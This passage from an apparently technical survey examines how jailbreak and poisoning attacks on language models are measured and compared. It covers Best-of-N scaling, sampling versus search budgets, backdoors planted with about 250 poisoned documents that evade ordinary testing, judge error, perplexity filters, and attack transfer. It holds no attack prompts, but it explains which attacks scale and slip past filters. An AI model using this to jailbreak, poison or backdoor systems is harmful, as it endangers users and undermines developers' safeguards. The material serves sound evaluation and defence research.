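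| Request | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| D | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| True average | 2.8% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |
| Formula with p = 2.8% | 2.8% | 25% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Request A accounts for most of the 2.8%, but an attempt on it soon succeeds, and further attempts don't help the attacker. The remaining requests are hard, and the attacker's chance of success on them is far below 2.8%.

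*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that repeatedly makes small random changes to a request and sends each version to the model until one works. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the attack succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The success rate rose more slowly than it would have if all the requests had been equally hard, in which case 1,000 attempts would have been enough for 99.5% of them. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 89% within 10,000 attempts.

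Hughes and colleagues found that success on most models roughly followed a power law:

−log(average success rate) = a × n^(−b)

The figures for Claude imply a b of about 0.28. At that value, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the negative log of the success rate, which is the same as taking the square root of the rate. With each tenfold increase in attempts, a success rate of 50% would rise to about 70%, then 84%, then 91%.

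Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this slow curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Using the same data, they confirmed that each request follows the fast formula. After n attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with a p below about 1/n. If the share of requests with such a small p shrinks in proportion to n^(−b), so does the share of failures, and the average follows a power law. They proved that the average can follow a power law only if the hard requests are distributed this way. Attacks on one model, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), did not fit the power law, and their success rate rose faster. Every request to it had succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

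The power law may only be an approximation for the other models too. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) models each request as a barrier with a fixed part and a part that varies with each random change to the text. In this model, very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so b rises slowly with more attempts. Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 changes per request and predicted the success rates at 10,000 changes on open models from 2024. Most of the experiments added random noise to the embeddings, which requires white-box access, but a check using character changes gave similar results.

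A rising b would explain an error in the earlier forecasts. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success at 10,000, their forecasts for text were off by only 4.4 percentage points on average. But they consistently underestimated success for the models that were easiest to break. The two theories differ little over a tenfold increase in attempts, but the difference could matter a great deal to a developer extrapolating from 1,000 attempts to a million.

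Biroli also suggests that reports of a sudden speed-up at large budgets reflect the size of the benchmark. In the invented table, only request D can still fail after 10,000 attempts, so from then on the average follows D's curve. It would not do so if the table included harder requests.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one if it sees 1,000 of them. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand.

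#### Searching or sampling?

An attacker can spend computation on improving the text or on drawing more answers to the text they have. Beyer and colleagues worked out how many 256-token answers one could draw for the price of one search step:

| Method | Answers per search step |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 322 |
| GCG with the REINFORCE objective | 392 |

A GCG run of 250 steps uses as much computation as generating 23,000 answers, but the standard procedure samples only one answer at the end. Skipping two steps would free enough computation to sample 184 more. Beyer and colleagues found that moving computation from searching to sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation. Sampling 100 to 200 answers matched the standard procedure's success with the least computation, reducing it by a factor of about 100 in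 the best case.

They also compared the text at each step of a search with the text at the first step. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, reliably improved the text. With the other methods, much of the apparent benefit of longer searching may come from having more attempts.

More sampling can change which model looks safer. After 250 steps of GCG, a single answer was harmful for 20% of requests to Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). With 50 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 87% of requests to Gemma and 79% to Llama. Gemma's risk must be spread more evenly over the requests, while Llama has more requests that almost never produce a harmful answer. A comparison is therefore unfair if one side gets more attempts. The study covered only open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so how much extra sampling helps against larger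 models is unknown.

All of this assumes that the attacker can try again. A jailbreaker usually can and needs only one success, so it hardly matters that the texts found by Hughes and colleagues worked only about 20% of the time when sent again. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page gets one attempt per visitor and may never see the result. The number of visitors then takes the place of n, and the damage grows in proportion to it. If the instruction works 1% of the time, 10,000 visits lead to about 100 victims.

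### Larger target models

For attacks that search for their text, a larger target mainly means a larger bill. Beyer and colleagues use a standard estimate for running a model forwards:

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Computing the gradients adds about twice as many operations as the forward pass takes. If the request, suffix and target opening total 70 tokens, GCG's 256,000 scorings on a model with 8 billion parameters take about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, close to the 3 × 10¹⁷ that Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed for each run in their benchmark. A model ten times as large would take ten times as many operations.

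Small experiments can't show well whether larger models are harder to break. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, warn that many attacks improve with more computation. A test with a fixed amount of computation on a handful of model sizes therefore supports only limited conclusions, because a large model that resists an attack in that test might fail when the attack uses more computation.

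Training poisoning has better evidence on size, thanks to the study by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computation. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough at every size contain about 420,000 tokens, a share of the data that shrinks as the models grow:

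| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In this table, the larger models were also trained on more data. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data. They trained each of the resulting eight combinations of model and dataset three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models. The amount of clean data made little difference even when the model stayed the same size. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poison by clean data.

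Souly and colleagues got the same result in experiments that used less compute. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. How well the model learned to switch from English to German depended on how many poisoned examples it had seen, not on the percentage. However, models learn from data in batches, and when a batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate learning steps to learn the backdoor, however many poisoned examples each step contains.

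They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 again had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

If the pattern holds, larger models are easier to poison, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. But the pattern may not hold for a finished commercial assistant. Training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives later safety training. A more complex backdoor,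 such as one that makes an agent act harmfully only in certain situations, might also need more poisoned examples, and that number might grow with model size.

### Which properties predict scaling?

| What grows | What best predicts the result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | Whether the method builds the text token by token, swaps tokens in a fixed length or trains a generator | Strong for cost, which follows from the algorithm; weak for success |
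| Output | How much of the answer the objective takes into account | Moderate; success rises, but control over the whole answer is unproven |
| Requests covered | Whether the search used many requests, and whether the attacker wants the same thing from each | Moderate; some results come from the requests used in the search |
| Budget | Whether the attacker can retry, and how unevenly difficulty is spread over the requests | Strong up to about 10,000 attempts |
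| Target model | For a search, the number of parameters; for training poisoning, the number of poisoned documents | Strong for the cost of a search; good for simple backdoors up to 13 billion parameters |

Nearly every feature table includes access level, which determines who can carry out an attack. It isn't one of these predictors, because two white-box methods can differ completely in how the resources they need grow.

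An attack can also scale in one of the five ways and not in others. Best-of-N keeps improving with more attempts, but it has to start again for every request. A universal suffix covers new requests with almost no extra computation, but finding it takes a computationally expensive search, especially on a larger model. A single "scalable" column would mark both methods "yes" for opposite reasons.

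## When can attack success rates be compared?

Xu and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama 2, while Nurlanov and colleagues report 43.9%. Both figures can be right, because a success rate also depends on the requests, the number of attempts, the judge, and the settings of the attack and the target. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions under which a difference between two rates is evidence about the attacks or the models, and argue that many published comparisons don't meet these conditions.

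### What a success rate estimates

In their main example, an imaginary team tests its new jailbreak method, T, against an older one, C, on the same model. T succeeds on 65% of requests and C on 40%, so T did better in that test. But the team wants to claim that T is the better method, and that claim also covers requests the team never tried.

Medical researchers face the same problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The researchers care about future patients, so they treat these figures as estimates of survival probabilities in a wider population. They would dismiss a trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

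For a jailbreak, the probability behind the rate is

attack success probability = P(the answer to a random request meets the success criteria)

An attack's probability of success depends on what counts as a harmful answer (the success criteria), which requests matter and how often each comes up (the distribution of goals), and conditions such as the attacker's access and budget. In an experiment, a judge stands in for the success criteria, and a finite list of requests stands in for the distribution of goals.

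Chouldechova and colleagues derive two requirements from this. The two probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the measured rates must estimate them well (measurement validity). A precise definition isn't enough to make a measurement useful. For example, one could define a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

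A larger sample reduces the role of chance but doesn't fix either problem. With 20 requests per method, the 25-point gap between T and C has a 95% margin of error of about 30 points, and with 100 requests the margin is about 13. But the comparison would be misleading at any sample size if T had ten attempts at each request and C had one.

### One answer against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation. It varies the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token. They reported success on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG.

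Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rates for Generation Exploitation and GCG estimate different things. For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked one for the judge to assess. GCG got one answer per request. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98%. A fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 texts that GCG produces during its search and count a success if any of them worked.

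To find out whether the settings themselves mattered, the researchers drew 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, single answers succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

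An invented example shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do, so the success rate is 20% whether the model gives one answer per request or 49. At a high temperature, each of the ten succeeds a fifth of the time, so the rate is still 20% with one answer but almost 100% with 49. The real shift was less extreme, and on the smaller Llama 2 chat model the single-answer rate did rise with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

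Extra attempts can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. In a 2024 evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 attempts per request but sent each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%.

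The 83% is itself doubtful, because it came from a different judge than the 88% and may include false alarms, which build up over repeated attempts. When Beyer and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests, using a judge designed to raise few false alarms, success fell sharply at high temperatures because the text became incoherent. Still, an attack that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 attempts at the plain request.

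Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. Chu and colleagues use "top-1" to mean that a request counts as a success if any of the attack's prompts works on it. The GPTFuzzer paper uses it to mean the success rate of the single best prompt. If an attack has two prompts and each works on a different half of the requests, its top-1 rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

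"Equal budget" also needs a definition. A small model takes less computation to query, so a fixed amount of computation allows more attempts against it. Beyer and colleagues therefore equalise computation per parameter when they compare models.

### Requests that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without an attack, their judge counted from 31% (on Llama 2) to 52% (on Vicuna) of the requests as successes, and 80–94% in some categories. That could mean the models were very unsafe.

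Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, but this is poor evidence that the models broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests in this category and clearly not for two, with seven borderline. Many of the ten ask only whether the model *can* do something. No reasonable reading of the policies forbids another of the study's requests, "Can you explain the paid subscription model of adult websites?"

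Success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the requests about adult content were easier to get answered. If both sets were samples of what users really ask, the comparison would show which kind of harmful answer is more common in ordinary use, but not which safeguard is weaker.

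### How judge error can reverse a ranking

A judge can miss a real success or flag a failure by mistake. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where the hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it measures 46% for one and 60% for the other. The figures imply a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

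With slightly different numbers, the better attack comes out worse. In this invented test, each attack gets one attempt at 100 requests:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 40 |
| Successes the judge recognises | 40 (80%) | 38 (95%) |
| Failures the judge flags by mistake | 1 (2%) | 9 (15%) |
| Measured success rate | 41% | 47% |
| Judge's accuracy | 89% | 89% |

If the error rates are known, one can undo the damage by solving the formula for the true rate:

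true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives 0.39/0.78 = 50% for attack A and 0.32/0.80 = 40% for attack B. The correction needs separate error rates for each attack, which means labelling some of the answers to each attack by hand. If the same pair of error rates were used for both attacks, B would still have the higher success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges' errors do differ in this way. One group found that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks that use gibberish may also make a model ramble, and some judges count the rambling as success. In tests of one attack on two models from 2024, changing the judge reversed which model had the higher success rate. A rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude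 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

A judge's instructions can matter as much as the model it uses. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared six judges with human labels on 2,000 answers. Two of the judges used the same model, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), with different instructions. One missed 42% of the successes and counted 3% of the failures as successes, while the other missed 6% and miscounted 10%. For an attack with a true success rate of 50%, the first would give a measured rate of about 31% and the second 52%. The published error rates pool five attacks and four models, so they can't be used to correct the score of any one attack.

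### One fluency limit for every attack

Some attacks produce gibberish and others produce fluent prose, so comparing their success rates alone ignores how easily a filter could catch them. Boreiko and colleagues addressed this with a threat model that sets the same perplexity limit for every attack.

They measure perplexity with an n-gram model, which is a table of how often short runs of tokens occur. Theirs uses pairs of tokens, counted in text and code totalling about a trillion tokens:

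P(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

They add one to the count of each pair, so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens, which contain seven pairs, is then

perplexity = (product of 1/P over the seven pairs)^(1/7)

An attack text is allowed only if every eight-token stretch has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary stretches meet. For example, if one pair of adjacent tokens in a stretch has a probability of one in a billion and every other pair has a probability of one in 100, the perplexity is 1,000 and the stretch passes. If three pairs have a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity rises to 100,000 and the stretch fails. The limit doesn't depend on the target model's probabilities, so it is the same for every target. Anyone can also look up which pairs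 made a text fail.

The researchers ran five attacks on ten open models, with 300 requests, the same system prompt and the same judge. They tested each attack in its original form and re-tuned to stay within the limit. The average success rates were as follows.

| Attack | Original, no limit | Original, with the limit | Re-tuned, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | about 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 0% | 24% |
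| AutoDAN-Liu | 22% | little change | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | little change | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | little change | 10% |

PRS is a random search that starts from a hand-written template. Applying the limit to the original attacks moved PRS and GCG from the top of the ranking to the bottom, below the three methods designed to write fluent text. Re-tuning restored the original order. A developer who tested only the original attacks behind such a filter would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which ones to worry about. PRS came first on all ten models, but GCG came second on only six, so GCG's ranking is much less certain.

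The comparison is still unequal in some respects. PRS has a template and GCG doesn't, and in Ben-Tov and Sharif's controlled benchmark the layout of the input mattered more than the search. The attacks also kept different stopping rules, so Boreiko and colleagues counted the computation each one used but didn't make it equal. Their count leaves out the work that went into ready-made templates, so, as they point out, an attacker who copied finished jailbreaks from a list would appear to have used no computation.

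The choice of limit also affects the scores. In a smaller test on Llama 2, PRS scored about 25% under a stricter limit that rejected 5% of ordinary text, and 62% under the standard limit. Rejection rates also vary widely by language. The standard limit rejects 0.3% of the English requests and 69% of the same requests in Finnish, so it isn't a fair test of attacks written in Finnish.

### How far the set-up moves the result

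The evaluation by Hong and colleagues covers 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences. In the main experiment, every combination faced the same 100 requests, with answers of at most 512 tokens and a judge that read only the answer. They also ran tests that varied other parts of the set-up. These are some of the differences they found, without any defence:

| What varied | What was measured | Success rate |
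|---|---|---|
| Target | Average of the same 16 attacks | 4.7% on GPT-5.2, 49.2% on DeepSeek-V3 |
| Access | Average on the same five open models | 36.8% for black-box attacks, 42.3% for white-box ones |
| Configuration | One attack on Qwen3, with four different helper models | 27% to 61% |
| Requests | Two sets of 50, with no attack | 46.4% and 89.3% |
| Judge's input | The same 100 answers, judged twice | 18% and 89% |

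**Target.** A low success rate doesn't always mean that a model is safe. Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests, but to only 24.8% on average when an attack rewrote them. Often it simply couldn't work out what the rewritten request was asking. This makes it useful to split the success rate into parts:

rate under attack = rate without attack + newly harmful − no longer harmful

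Under attack, the six hosted models gave harmful answers 26.5% of the time. This is the 10.3% that were harmful without an attack, plus the 20.4% that the attacks turned from harmless to harmful, minus the 4.2% that they turned from harmful to harmless. For the five open models, the same calculation is 36.0% + 21.2% − 20.3%, or about 37%. The hosted models look safer under attack, but the attacks turned harmless answers into harmful ones about equally often in both groups. The ranking of attacks also depends on the target model, since three different attacks ranked first among the six hosted models.

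**Access.** The two averages are close, but the success rates of the four white-box attacks ranged from 8.2% to 72.2%. An attack's use of the model's weights is therefore a poor guide to how often it will succeed.

In the test on Qwen3, the helper model wrote part of the attack text. Two of the four helpers sometimes refused, and each refusal counted as a failed attack. Those two had nearly the same success rate, 44% and 42%, but only 18 requests succeeded with both, so attacks with similar rates can exploit quite different weaknesses.

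Hong and colleagues chose two sets of 50 requests from 300 candidates: those that models answered most often and those they answered least often. Using only one set would have changed the baseline, the success rate without any attack, by 43 points. In the selection test, which used 29 models and seven judges, the 100 chosen requests had an average baseline of 68%. In the main experiment, which used 11 models and one judge, the average was 22%.

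**Judge's input.** The HarmBench judge is given the answer and a description of the behaviour to look for. For one set of answers, it classified 18% as harmful when the description was the original request and 89% when it was the attack text. A judge given only the answers classified 61% as harmful. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so it isn't known which figure is most accurate. The choice of judge also determined whether one defence, RPO, appeared to help, since attack success rose by 3.2 points according to one judge and fell by 2.0 points according to another.

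Repeating a test can also change which model has the higher attack success rate. In the main run with GPTFuzzer, the rate was 97% for Qwen3 and 90% for Llama 3.1, but three further runs on the same requests averaged 93.7% for Qwen3 and 100% for Llama 3.1.

The two controlled evaluations rank GCG and AutoDAN-Liu in opposite orders. Boreiko and colleagues measured success rates of 24% for GCG and 19% for AutoDAN-Liu, while Hong and colleagues measured 8.2% for GCG and 60.9% for AutoDAN-Liu. That 8.2% is far below the 36% that the same models reached with no attack. The two evaluations used different models, requests and judges. Hong and colleagues also list a batch size of 1 for GCG. If that means one candidate per step instead of the usual 512, it would explain much of the gap. Fixed conditions make a comparison fair only if they let every attack work properly.

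### What rough rates can still show

An attack that works even once shows that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They call such a result an "existence proof" and limit their criticism to comparisons. A person, and not just a judge model, must have checked the harmful answer, but it doesn't matter how the tester chose the request or how many attempts it took.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. PRS had a success rate of about 0% under the fluency limit, which rose to 82% after re-tuning. A verified success rate is therefore a lower bound on a model's vulnerability under the tested conditions, because a better attack could succeed more often.

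Some rankings also survive an unreliable judge. Suppose that two attacks face the same requests with the same number of attempts, and that for both attacks the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate are at most e. If the measured rates are r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the higher, then

true rate of the first ≥ (r₁ − e) / (1 − e)

true rate of the second ≤ r₂ / (1 − e)

The first attack is therefore really better whenever r₁ − r₂ is greater than e. T's 25-point lead over C would hold under any judge with error rates below 25%. With the fluency limit, PRS led GCG by 58 points, far more than the judge's errors could plausibly explain. GCG led AutoDAN-Liu by only 5 points, and the judge missed 18% of the successes in the hand-labelled sample, so their order is uncertain. The rule covers only judge error, so a comparison that satisfies it can still be wrong because of chance or unequal numbers of attempts.

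### What a comparison should report

Readers usually can't reconstruct missing details later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Their recommendations and those of Hong and colleagues, together with the problems above, suggest the following minimum:

- a written definition of success that settles borderline answers
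- the source of the requests, how the researchers chose them, and how often they succeed without an attack
- the target's version and test date, its system prompt, decoding settings and answer length, and any defences
- the attacker's access, the settings of each attack, any templates or helper models, and how much tuning each attack received
- the number of answers per request, the rule for combining them into one result, and the total queries and computation, with the plain request given the same number of attempts
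- the judge's version and instructions, the text it reads, and its miss and false-alarm rates for each attack and each target, measured against human labels
- the margin of error, and the verdict on every answer, so that other people can recalculate the rates

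## Can any attack be called the most general?

Researchers describe attacks as "general", "generic" or "unified", and these words can refer to at least five different strengths:

- serving many objectives, such as jailbreaking and retrieval poisoning
- covering many requests with one text
- working on many models
- needing little access to the target
- surviving many defences

An attack that does well on one of these often does badly on another.

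| Strength | An attack that has it | Where the same attack falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Many objectives | Adversarial Decoding | Needs token probabilities for jailbreaks |
| Many requests | A universal GCG suffix | Takes white-box access to build, and is usually easy for a perplexity filter to catch |
| Many models | Best-of-N | Starts again for every request and may need thousands of attempts |
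| Little access | PAIR | Has been used almost entirely for jailbreaks |
| Many defences | An attack tailored to each defence | Needs new work for every defence |

A dominance test can't show which attack is the most general here, because the result depends on which columns a table includes, and neither Adversarial Decoding's feature table nor ECHO's covers all five strengths.

It also matters whether a claim of generality concerns a method or a text the method produces. Best-of-N works on many models because the attacker runs it afresh on each one, but a text it produces for one model may fail on another.

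### The case for a general attack

Adversarial Decoding has a good claim to the first strength. Its search needs only a score for each candidate text, so Zhang and colleagues say a new objective "requires only implementing a corresponding scorer". They support this with three tasks: retrieval poisoning, jailbreaking, and jailbreaking past a safety filter.

The evidence for optimisers in general is broader. Ben-Tov and Sharif applied several to tasks they weren't built for. A random search designed for jailbreaks poisoned a retrieval collection through OpenAI's online embedding service. GCG found a text that misled a prompt-injection detector. GCG also recovered prompts for images, which isn't an attack in the usual sense. It searched for a text whose embedding matched that of a given picture, using CLIP, a pair of encoders that places texts and pictures in the same space. An image generator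 then produced a similar picture from the recovered text. These small demonstrations show that an optimiser can work on a new task, but they don't measure how reliably it does so.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also repeated their full comparison of 14 optimisers on retrieval poisoning. Each run added 30 tokens to a passage that made a malicious statement about a concept. The optimiser searched for tokens that would bring the passage's embedding close to the average embedding of half the queries about that concept. Four embedding models, eight concepts and three random starts gave 96 tasks. The optimisers kept their settings from the jailbreak test.

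PAL came first again, with an average rank of 2.3, followed by MAC at 2.5 and GCG at 3.1. The gaps between these three are too small to separate them statistically. The whole ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking for jailbreaks. The usual formula is

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of optimisers and d is the difference between an optimiser's positions in the two rankings. With 14 optimisers, 0.94 means that the squared differences add up to about 27, as they would if every optimiser had moved by 1.4 places. The ranking also predicted what an attacker cares about. Optimisers that reached a lower loss got their passages into the top ten more often, even for the half of the queries that the search hadn't used (a correlation of 0.95).

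This is good evidence that a strong optimiser for one task will be strong for the other. It is weaker evidence for tasks that differ more, because both of these tasks involve finding a short string of tokens that lowers a loss computed from an open model. A ranking also leaves out the success rates, so an optimiser could come first on both tasks and still fail at one most of the time.

Adversarial Decoding's search method ranked below most others in the jailbreak version of the comparison, but every method was scored on the same loss, so readability did not count.

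### Adversarial Decoding against its rivals

The preprint of *Adversarial Decoding* compares jailbreak success rates on three open models from 2023 and 2024, using 200 requests from HarmBench. An asterisk marks a figure that Zhang and colleagues copied from another paper.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Decoding | 73.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| BEAST | 64.5% | 69.5% | 89.0%* |
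| COLD | – | – | 86.0%* |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | – | – | 80.5%* |
| AutoDAN-Liu | – | 47.3%* | 66.0%* |
| GCG | 21.6%* | 59.2%* | 65.5%* |
| PAIR | 16.6%* | 50.2%* | 53.5%* |

Adversarial Decoding ranks first on Llama 3.1, second on Qwen2.5 and fourth on Vicuna. The paper still describes the method's prompts as more effective than those of other methods.

Only two of the comparisons between Adversarial Decoding and other attacks come from the same experiment, and both are with BEAST, one on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen2.5. With 200 requests per attack, the 95% margin of error for a difference is about nine points. Adversarial Decoding scored nine points higher than BEAST on Llama 3.1, which is borderline, and three points lower on Qwen2.5, which could easily be chance.

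The copied figures are even weaker evidence. BEAST's 89.0% on Vicuna comes from the paper that introduced BEAST, where its success rate depended on the time allowed. The other copied figures come from two 2024 papers. One appeared in February, before Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 was released, so some entries in the columns for those models probably describe older ones. The copied figures therefore can't show that Adversarial Decoding beats GCG by 52 points on Llama 3.1.

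BEAST also did slightly better at retrieval. With the Contriever encoder, its documents ranked first for 24.0% of queries and reached the top five for 53%, compared with 18.4% and 46% for Adversarial Decoding. With GTE-Qwen, a stronger encoder, the two methods tied at 7.0% for first place and were half a percentage point apart for the top five. Both did far better than a control in which GPT-4o wrote a passage that repeated the keyword. That passage reached Contriever's top five for 6% of queries, so the search does help. BEAST was slightly ahead on the third task too.

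Zhang and colleagues reply that BEAST's higher rates don't matter in practice because its text is so easy to filter out. This reply is strong because their readability filter rejected 81.8% of BEAST's retrieval documents and none of Adversarial Decoding's. If the filter rejects the same shares of the documents that were successfully retrieved, BEAST's top-five rate with Contriever drops from 53% to about 10%, while Adversarial Decoding's stays at 46%. The same calculation for jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 puts Adversarial Decoding ahead by 57% to 38%. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from two versions of the paper, which used different beam widths for retrieval.

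The reply doesn't account for COLD, however. Zhang and colleagues' own feature table lists COLD's text as readable, yet COLD has a success rate of 86.0% on Vicuna. AutoDAN-Zhu, which the table lists as readable on weak models, has a rate of 80.5%. Both figures are copied from elsewhere, and the table lists jailbreaking as the only objective for either method. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that one method can serve every objective and be the best at each.

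The filter test also puts BEAST at a disadvantage, because nobody re-tuned BEAST to pass it. Re-tuning GCG restored most of its success under Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity limit. The obvious way to re-tune BEAST would be to add a readability score to its beam search, which would make it very close to Adversarial Decoding.

### Why success may not carry over to another model

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains when an adversarial text that works on one model could work on another. It distinguishes between attacks that change a model's input and attacks that change its internal representation, meaning the intermediate numbers the model computes from the input.

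Two tiny models each turn the same input into two numbers and output one of them. The first stores (3, 1) and outputs the first number. The second always stores the same numbers in the opposite order, here (1, 3), and outputs the second, so both models output 3. If an attacker subtracts 4 from the first stored number in each model, the first model outputs −1, but the second still outputs 3. If the attacker instead finds an input that makes the first model store (−1, 1), the second stores (1, −1), and both output −1.

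Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two models compute the same function, any attack on the input does the same harm to both. For attacks on the representation, they consider a second model whose representation is a random rotation of the first's. The share of the attack's effect that carries over is then the cosine of a random angle, and its average size is roughly

√(2 / (π × H))

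where H is how many numbers the representation contains. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

Their experiments mostly fit the theory. They attacked language models with soft prompts, which are optimised embeddings placed before the request, similar to the blends of tokens in continuous relaxation before the final rounding. Soft prompts built on one model seldom worked on independently developed models, but they did work across 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model. Fine-tuning had left those versions with nearly the same representations, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

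Text attacks can transfer between models because text is an input, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will, since real models don't compute the same function. When Gupta and colleagues built GCG suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others, a single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across models. It tended to be higher on models built from the same underlying language model.

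The same gap probably explains a limitation of Adversarial Decoding. Zhang and colleagues report that documents from current methods, including their own, transfer poorly across encoders, though they give no figures. The documents are ordinary text, but two encoders trained differently can give the same passage quite different scores. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a company uses may therefore have to guess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defence could exploit this poor transfer.

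#### What makes a suffix transfer?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. They used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four small open models from 2023 and 2024, then tested them on other requests and other models.

Their analysis relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found inside many models. To compute it, one averages a model's internal activations over harmful requests and subtracts the average over harmless ones. A request whose activation lies far along this direction is one that the model tends to refuse. The push of a suffix is how far it moves the activation back:

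push = (activation without suffix · refusal direction) − (activation with suffix · refusal direction)

For example, suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a suffix moves a request's activation from (5, 1) to (2, 3). The push is 5 − 2 = 3. The suffix also moves the activation sideways by 2, which Ball and colleagues call the orthogonal shift.

Suffixes that pushed a model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction worked on more requests, and requests whose activations lay less along that direction were easier to jailbreak. Movement perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, by an amount that varied between models. Similarity in meaning between requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had built them for but succeeded on others. How widely an attack text works therefore depends on the request and the target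 model as well as the text.

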